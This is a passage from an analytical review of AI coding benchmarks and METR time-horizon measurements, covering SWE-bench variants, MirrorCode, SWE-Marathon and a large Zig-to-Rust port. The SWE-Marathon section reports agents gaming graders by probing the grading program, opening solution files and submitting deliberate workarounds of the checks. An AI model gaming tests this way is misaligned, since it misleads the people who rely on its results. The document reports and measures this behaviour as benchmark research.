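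Verified is narrow as well. More than 40% of its tasks come from Django, and the median fix changes four lines, according to Raykar (2025). Deng and colleagues counted 161 tasks that need a change of one or two lines. Epoch AI judged that most Verified tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, but that a near-perfect score would still be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. That seems right for models that had not memorised the fixes, but it is a weaker claim than saying a model can do a software engineer's job.

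### Larger requests

Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less contaminated. They excluded trivial edits and chose 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 23 carry licences that could create legal problems for a company training on the code, and the other 18 are private codebases of startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the startups' tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. The researchers attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating company code. The models may also have seen the public code in training, or the startups' tasks may have been harder.

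Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Private code may still be much harder. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) reported results on code licensed from other businesses, and the best system, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own harness, scored 38.8%. This is weak evidence, though, because the benchmark has only ten tasks.

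Two audits found that SWE-bench Pro had many of the same faults as Verified. Datacurve, which makes training data for coding models, published one in May 2026 while launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used an AI judge to decide whether each solution worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. The result favoured the product Datacurve was promoting, the sample was small, and AI judges make mistakes.

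OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because it had recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up Verified, but its audit that July was still unfavorable. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It attributed much of the problem to developers writing tests to confirm their own fixes rather than to grade someone else's. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

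DeepSWE does not use old pull requests. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote 113 new tasks for 91 repositories, never published the solutions to those projects, and wrote graders that check what the program does rather than how the code is arranged. In the *SWE-at-Scale* tests, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 97.0% on Verified but 58.7% on DeepSWE. GLM-5.3-Flash, another light model, scored 94.0% and 63.4%, so the order of the two reversed. Datacurve had promised clearer separation between the leading models, but the separation did not last long. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two others all scored between 71.4% and 72.3%.

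Vrdoljak and colleagues responded to that crowding with 100 new tasks. They work for Toptal, a company that hires out freelance engineers, and the benchmark also serves as advertising for the company's network of experts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3% with partial credit, but only 26.6% of its attempts earned full marks. These scores are low partly because the team chose tasks that current models found difficult.

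*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) expands each task to a whole software release. The agent reads the release notes for the next version of a program and the discussions they link to, and must make all the changes in one go. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of these 48 tasks. The best of the 18 models tested, GPT-5.4, solved 25%, one task more than GPT-5.2.

Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because a single failed test fails the entire release. Suppose a release contains five changes and a model gets each one right 72.8% of the time. If the changes are independent, it will complete all five only about 20% of the time (0.728⁵ ≈ 0.20). This calculation is rough, since releases vary in size and their changes affect one another, but it means that a fall from 73% to 23% doesn't by itself show that models become less reliable as they work longer.

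*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also used version upgrades, but scored each upgrade in parts, typically five. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.1% of the upgrades in full and earned 69% of the credit for parts. If success on one part were independent of success on the others, it would have completed only about 16% of the upgrades, so the failures must be concentrated in certain upgrades. The researchers found that models often finished several parts and then stalled where the parts had to work together.

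| Benchmark | Size of the reference solution | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | median 4 lines (Raykar) | 96.2%, November 2026 (*From Repositories to Training Environments*) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | average 107 lines in 4 files, across the whole benchmark (Deng and colleagues) | 80.3%, by July 2026 (OpenAI) |
| DeepSWE | average 668 lines (Datacurve) | 72.3%, October 2026 (Vrdoljak and colleagues) |
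| ExpertCrowd-SWE | median 471 lines in 4.5 files (Vrdoljak and colleagues) | 67.3% with partial credit, October 2026 (Vrdoljak and colleagues) |
| SWE-EVO | average 611 lines in 21 files (Le and colleagues) | 25%, GPT-5.4 (Le and colleagues) |
| RoadmapBench | median 3,700 lines in 51 files (Xu and colleagues) | 39.1%, May 2026 (Xu and colleagues) |

The number of lines in a solution is an imperfect guide to difficulty. GPT-5.4 solved 29.6% of RoadmapBench, slightly more than its 25% on SWE-EVO, although RoadmapBench's solutions are about six times as long. This is possibly because RoadmapBench's instructions are more exact, down to the names and default values of new functions, so the agent has less to infer. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested on these two benchmarks, and would probably score considerably higher, given how quickly scores on SWE-bench Pro rose.

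### Context in the repository, and experience that nobody measures

Agents have become good at using the context in a repository. In 2023, Claude 2 failed about 94% of SWE-bench tasks even when it was given the relevant lines. The leading agents now find those lines themselves, in codebases of hundreds of thousands of lines, and usually write a fix that passes the tests.

However, the designers of these benchmarks try to leave out any task that depends on knowledge from outside the repository. OpenAI's reviewers discarded vague issues. Deng and colleagues added lists of requirements, with the names of functions that the tests expected. Vrdoljak and colleagues let task authors rely on unwritten conventions that an agent could infer from the code, but prohibited facts that appear nowhere in the repository. These exclusions are reasonable, because it's unfair to fail an agent for not knowing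 something it could not have found out. But an employee at the wholesaler with the forgotten rounding dispute does work that depends on such facts. Tasks that a benchmark designer would reject as broken may be ordinary at a company, and a high score is little evidence of how an agent would handle them.

These benchmarks also can't measure whether an agent learns from one task to the next because, like most benchmarks, they start every task afresh. SWE-bench Verified includes more than 200 Django tasks. A human developer who completed them would know where to find Django's validators and how its maintainers like tests to be written, but an agent starts each task without anything it learned from the earlier ones.

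*SWE Context Bench* (2026) makes the same criticism of SWE-bench and several other repository benchmarks. The criticism also applies to SWE-bench-Live, which uses recent issues, and SWE-EVO, which uses whole releases. Some researchers have therefore put SWE-bench tasks back into chronological order and let the agent keep its experience from one task to the next.

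## Measuring task length in human time: METR's time horizons

Percentage scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-EVO are not directly comparable, and either benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. METR instead reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take people two hours, with a higher success rate on shorter tasks and a lower one on longer tasks.

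Time horizons are measured in human hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, so a horizon doesn't show how long a model can run without supervision.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

The method starts with tasks of very different lengths. The original suite, which Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 were single steps in a programmer's work, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and took people one to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the programmer works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. The other seven, from a set called RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems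 of eight hours each.

METR then timed people on the tasks. For HCAST, it paid professionals to work in the same computer environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid a bonus to those who finished faster than the others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. On RE-Bench, everyone had about eight hours to do as well as they could, and their average score became the pass mark for the models.

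Next, each agent attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes because an agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

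Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply p falls each time t doubles. METR's software finds the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

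Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1. A 16-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + e¹), or about 27%. A two-hour task is two doublings shorter, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The same formula gives the task length for any other success rate, such as about 3.1 hours for 80%.

Measured slopes have been shallower than this. In the original paper, the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.6. With that slope, the model with the eight-hour horizon would have a 35% chance of completing the 16-hour task and only a 77% chance of completing the two-hour one.

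The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR initially estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at around a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

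### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months over this period, or slightly more than tripled each year.

METR's suite soon began to run out of tasks that models couldn't do. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives horizons on the new suite, with 95% confidence intervals. The first five are from January. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), after METR corrected a statistical mistake that had modestly inflated the horizons of recent models.

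| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

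The choice of tasks affects both the horizons and the trend. When METR changed task suites, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

The new suite also soon became inadequate. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already explained that most of the tasks used for the original measurements took contractors eight hours or less, so METR would have to build longer ones.

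METR published results on harder tasks that November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks include many that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did less well.

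A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's two January estimates. Progress is much faster than the original seven-month trend, but these figures don't show that it has sped up again since 2024. It is still ahead of the original forecast. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in the second half of 2027.

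### An outsider's hours and an insider's

The people METR times are skilled but mostly new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using the issues described earlier from METR's own repository, which were real work METR needed done. Contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The maintainers graded the contractors' and models' solutions by hand, as they would any pull request, from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (can be merged as is).

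In one issue, a program that drew charts stopped because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed the problem in five minutes and a contractor in 81, and both got full marks. The model o1 did well too, averaging 0.875 over six attempts.

Another issue consisted of a short title and one sentence stating that a statistical resampling routine did not reweight its data. A maintainer, who knew the codebase and did not have to work out what the sentence referred to, dealt with it in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25, because the solution still needed changes before it could be merged. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored zero in all 15 of their attempts.

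If the same ratios held for longer work, a task at the limit of a 27-hour horizon might take an established employee between an hour and a half and five and a half hours. That conversion is very rough, because it is based on a handful of short issues from one repository. The gap may well narrow on longer tasks, since a newcomer only has to learn a project's layout once. In the two cases above, the contractor was 16 times slower on the five-minute job and less than six times slower on the 20-minute one. Even so, 27 hours is better compared to a freelancer's first three or four days on an unfamiliar project than to three or four days of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

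The choice of whose time to count can also distort the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. The SWE-bench times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the codebase. METR's contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest issues. Weak models mostly solve easy issues, so their horizons came out too short, which made later progress look faster than it was.

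### How exact the horizons are

The longest time horizons depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks covered the lengths that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine learning exercises, and an AI company could easily buy training data for similar tasks.

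METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which prevents direct copying but not training on similar exercises. In a note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. METR considers these successes genuine because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

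METR answers this objection with a confidence interval, which allows for the chance that a different set of tasks would have given a different result. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and also gives a simple count, which is probably easier to interpret than the horizon. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

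The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and researchers or outside experts had estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors matter most for the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if someone overestimated its time. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the November suite are also estimates, so the 27-hour figure is uncertain for the same reason.

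METR's averages are also biased in the opposite direction because they leave out failed human attempts. On the longest tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed. If some of those people failed because the task was hard, the recorded times are too short. METR also applied its method to the human testers, who were paid for up to eight hours per task, and got a horizon of about an hour and a half. It considers this figure artificially low because the pay encouraged people to give up early and move on to something easier. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

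The doubling time is much less sensitive to such errors. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that makes all the tasks look longer raises every model's horizon by the same proportion without changing the growth rate. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the errors would differ between short and long tasks, and the trend could also be wrong.

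The shape of the fitted curve also produces some odd results. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than its real performance. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which is well within the confidence intervals.

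METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. On METR's 228 tasks, they found that difficulty for the models barely increased between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose almost steadily on either side of that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes was in this range, so the first few doublings after it may have required little real improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the horizons of today's models are well beyond this range.

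### Even odds on tidy tasks

Few people would leave an agent unsupervised on an important job if it had only a 50% chance of success. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability, but little more than an hour at 80%. METR replies that the two horizons grow at nearly the same rate. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR therefore expects a similar trend at 99%, but it can't check this because measuring a 99% horizon would require a great many very short tasks, and one broken task could distort the result.

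METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. A program scores the result, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, nobody else is involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign of this.

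Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this objection and rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This check is helpful but limited, because even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, and states on its website that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

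Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with those the METR trend implies for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. According to Faisal, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. This slower growth is harder to reconcile with METR's result on messy tasks.

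But the ratios of 33 and 41 are less certain than they look. The implied horizons Naam used were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. The ratios also depend on whose time the companies counted. If their employees estimated how long a task would take themselves, with everything they know about the project, then part of the gap comes from the difference between how long maintainers and contractors take.

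### Long tasks and learning

A long horizon is good evidence that a model can sustain its work. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Earlier models were bad at sustained work. Kwa and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed attempts. They found the same problem in only 2 of 32 failed attempts by o1.

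Some of the growth in horizons therefore probably comes from better in-context learning. We can't tell how much from the horizon, because METR records only whether the finished work passes. One of its eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulation 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor. A contractor might spend the first morning reading about graphics processors, while a model that learned this in training could start at once. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, even though the tasks required little context. A model that has already memorised such information can finish a long task without learning much along the way.

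If an agent learned as it worked, its risk of failure might fall as it got further into a task. The curves give only a weak hint of this. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether the risk of failing is the same for every hour of human work, so that success rates fall exponentially with task length. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then succeed on 84% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour ones, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In Kwa and colleagues' results, it was a sixth to a quarter. The models therefore failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than they would have under a constant risk.

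Differences between tasks must account for much of the shape of the curve, because GPT-5 passed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every attempt at another third. A mixture of easy and impossible tasks would produce the same pattern without any learning, so the curve alone does not show that agents become more reliable as they get to know a task.

Like most benchmarks, METR's starts every task afresh, so it can't measure learning across tasks. Some of its tasks would suit such a test, though. HCAST has groups of similar tasks, such as making a three-by-three crossword and making a five-by-five one, and a person who had done the first would have an advantage on the second.

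Kwa and colleagues connected horizons with learning when they chose one month as the landmark for their forecast. New employees begin to finish onboarding after about a month, so a model that could do month-long tasks might be able to pick up the context of a job as a new employee does. Cotra's account of long projects gives a reason to doubt this. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. A month's work is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces, some could plan and assign the work while others carried it out, and all could keep detailed records. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project so precisely might itself take two months. But to the extent that it did work, a group of agents could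 finish a month-long project without any one of them learning the context of the whole project.

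## Building a whole program in one run: MirrorCode

A time horizon combines results from many tasks of different lengths. Epoch AI and METR used the MirrorCode benchmark to test more directly for the largest program a model could build by itself. METR announced the first results in April 2026, in Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026), and the full benchmark followed in June. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, so that the new version produces exactly the same output as the original.

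### What the agent has to work with

The 25 target programs include Unix utilities (small command-line tools for everyday jobs), programming language interpreters, and software for bioinformatics, cryptography and file compression. All take typed commands and print text. Each is classed as small, medium or large, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months without AI.

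The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code. It also gets the program's documentation and a set of example tests. It has no internet access and can't use third-party libraries. The task specifies the language of the new version. On the public leaderboard, each program appears twice, usually once in Go, a popular language, and once in Ada, for which far less public code exists.

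Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which compare everything the new version prints, including error messages, with what the original prints. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of right answers. Its version also can't call the original, because the scorer copies the agent's code to a separate environment where the original is missing. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat in a trial, none succeeded against the current harness.

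MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. The MirrorCode leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each task. Earlier experiments had no time limit, and in one, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

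### A run on gotree

The best-known target is gotree, a toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Biologists use it to edit and compare evolutionary trees, which show how species descend from common ancestors. The details of the run below are invented, but the tools and rules are MirrorCode's.

The agent reads the documentation, then tests the original program on a tiny tree, `((A:1,B:2):1,C:3);`. In this tree, A and B are close relatives, C is a more distant one, and the numbers are branch lengths. The agent runs one command after another on the tree and records the output. Then it tries awkward inputs, such as a tree with no final semicolon or two species with the same name, because its version has to reproduce the error messages too.

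Small details such as number formatting matter here. If a branch has length 0.1, the original program prints 0.1, but a program in Ada would by default print 1.00000E-01. The documentation may not mention the original's number format, so the agent tries very large, very small and very long numbers until it has worked out the rule.

The agent also has to decide how to organise the code. An obvious plan has one module that reads trees, one that stores them, one that prints them, and a short module for each command. A poor early choice can lead to a lot of rework. For example, if the storage module keeps only names and branch lengths, and the agent later finds that some commands attach dates to points on the tree, it has to change the reading, storage and printing modules and then recheck every command that uses them. Translating a program whose code is visible differs mainly in that the agent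 can copy the original's structure.

The agent calls a tool that runs its code on the visible tests without ending the session. The gotree task has 2,001 tests. If it hides the average share, the agent sees about 1,320, and the other 680 or so check whether the agent has found general rules.

A job like this can outgrow the context window, in which case the harness uses compaction so the agent can continue. The agent might lose its reasons for storing dates the way it did, but its code is still on disk, it can rerun the original program to check any behaviour, and the visible tests show what still fails. MirrorCode therefore probably requires less memory from an agent than the length of the work suggests. An agent that works out the number format for the first command can use it in the other 40, which is learning within a task, but it starts the next program with none of that experience.

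Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command that edits dates. That one failed test makes the result a failure under the benchmark's rule, but it's reasonable to call it a working copy of gotree.

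Even the low end of the human estimate is about three times the 27-hour horizon that METR reported for public models in November, and Opus 4.7 was available months earlier. Models can evidently do much longer jobs than their average horizon suggests when they can check every detail against a working example, so the two figures are compatible. The human estimate is also wide, with a top figure more than eight times the bottom one.

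### Results by size and budget

In June, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, but none could fully rebuild a large one. Import AI (2026) reports that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

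Stronger models have come out since June, so these scores are probably well below what is possible now. The leaderboard has dropped the ten small programs, which makes its scores harder to compare with the June ones. Epoch AI still says the benchmark is not fully solved.

The effect of a larger budget is less clear. In the April experiments, agents were still making progress on the harder programs when they ran out of tokens. The announcement, reproduced in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a language for writing configuration files, with more tokens. The June experiments gave the large programs bigger budgets than the others, but no model finished any of the large programs.

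The extra tokens may still have improved the programs, because the scoring hides partial progress, as it does on SWE-EVO. The Decoder notes that models typically pass at least 90% of the tests on programs they fail to solve. With 2,000 independent tests and a 99.9% chance of passing each one, an agent's version would pass all of them only about 14% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). Real tests tend to fail together, but an agent could still improve for days while its score stayed at zero.

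### Two other tests of very long runs

MirrorCode covers only one kind of work. Two other benchmarks, FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon, include more kinds but give agents less time.

| | MirrorCode leaderboard | FrontierSWE v2 | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 (15 programs, two languages each) | 34 | 20 |
| Kind of work | Rebuilding command-line programs | Building software, speeding it up, scientific computing, visual reasoning, AI research | Rebuilding libraries and commercial products, machine learning, optimisation |
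| Time limit per attempt | 7 days | 20 hours | 2 to 10 hours |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Score | Average rate of passing every test | Average mark, from 0 to 100% | Share of attempts that pass the task's checks |

In one FrontierSWE task, an agent reimplements git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, in the programming language Zig. In another, it trains a model to forecast the weather, and in a third, it decodes speech from recordings of brain activity. The last two tasks have no original program to copy. An agent can measure whether its forecasts are improving, but it can't know how good they could be, so a graded score makes more sense than pass or fail.

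Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* explains that the benchmark's leaderboard shows the best, worst and average of the five attempts, which helps separate a model that occasionally does something impressive from one that does it every time. The second version dates from September 2026. On the first version, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed nearly every task, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

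Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set tasks in *SWE-Marathon* that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to write a C compiler, and another is to build a copy of the workplace chat service Slack. For some of the product copies, an AI agent also operates the finished program through its screen to catch faults that ordinary tests miss. The researchers tried 13 combinations of model and harness over 1,300 runs, and no combination passed more than 30% of the time. In a talk also called *SWE-Marathon*, Desai (2026) gives the best rate at that point as 26%.

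Opus 4.7 was among the models tested, so the low scores probably reflect the tasks and time limits more than weaker models. Of the 526 failures the researchers could attribute to the agent, 31% were timeouts. The agents didn't know how long they had, which would make it hard for anyone to plan a large project. Another 42% were submissions that did not work. In nearly every failure, there were signs that the agent could have found the fault before submitting if it had checked its work better.

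An agent attempted to game the grading in 13.8% of runs, for example by probing the grading program or opening a file of solutions. In 10.2% of runs, it submitted work containing a deliberate way around the checks. None of these submissions earned credit. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. Desai and colleagues treat the figures as minimums, since an agent can exploit a test without leaving a trace.

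The attempts were concentrated in tasks that involve rebuilding existing software, as every MirrorCode task does. This makes MirrorCode's separate scoring environment and hidden tests important to its results. Training on rewards can encourage agents to cheat, and without these safeguards, a long run would give such an agent many hours to find a shortcut.

SWE-Marathon also reports that one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row during a long run. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% in runs with the least such repetition and 3.2% in runs with the most. Runs that used more tokens did no better than others on the same task. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

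Runs that used compaction did even worse. With one open-source harness, Terminus 2, none of the 71 runs that summarised their history passed, while 8.9% of the other runs did. At the same rate, about six of the 71 would have passed. But we can't conclude that the summaries caused the failures, because an agent that is stuck or has a harder task is more likely to fill its context window and need compaction. The same problem affects the token comparison, so neither result shows that a larger budget would be useless.

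### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

A real project from May 2026 was far larger than gotree. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and wrote it in Zig. Programmers must manage memory themselves in Zig, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the work used an early version of the company's model Claude Fable 5, so he had some interest in presenting the result favourably.

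As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days supervising them. Before any translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide for the other copies. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work with git commands, so he changed their instructions to forbid those commands. He had two more copies of Claude review each change. These reviewers couldn't see the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. When he noticed long comments justifying doubtful workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the workarounds stopped within hours. In general, he corrected the process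 that produced the mistakes rather than the individual lines of code.

The existing tests were as important as the supervisor. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on either version of Bun. The Linux suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made almost 1.4 million separate checks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the agents finished the first translation in about two days, but nothing compiled. Once the code ran, the agents worked through the faults the tests found, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all platforms, and checked that none had been skipped.

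Even so, 19 known faults got through, all of which have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the expression inside an assertion (a check that something is true) always runs. The corresponding Rust check skips the expression in the version that users receive, so any other work the expression was meant to do doesn't happen. The port was still good enough for daily use. By July, Willison had found the Rust version running inside Claude Code on users' computers.

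Bun had about 33 times as many lines as gotree, but the agents could read the original code and keep its structure, while MirrorCode requires agents to design a program from its behaviour. Allowing for these differences, Bun is good evidence that MirrorCode measures something useful for porting software to a new language, where an exact reference already exists.

### How much the reference and the model's memory help

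Most software projects have no such reference. A customer may not know what they want, and a team may find out only after release that it built the wrong thing. An agent on MirrorCode can run the original program to settle any doubt about how its copy should behave. The task closely resembles the invented weather-service job, which was long but came with everything a newcomer needed.

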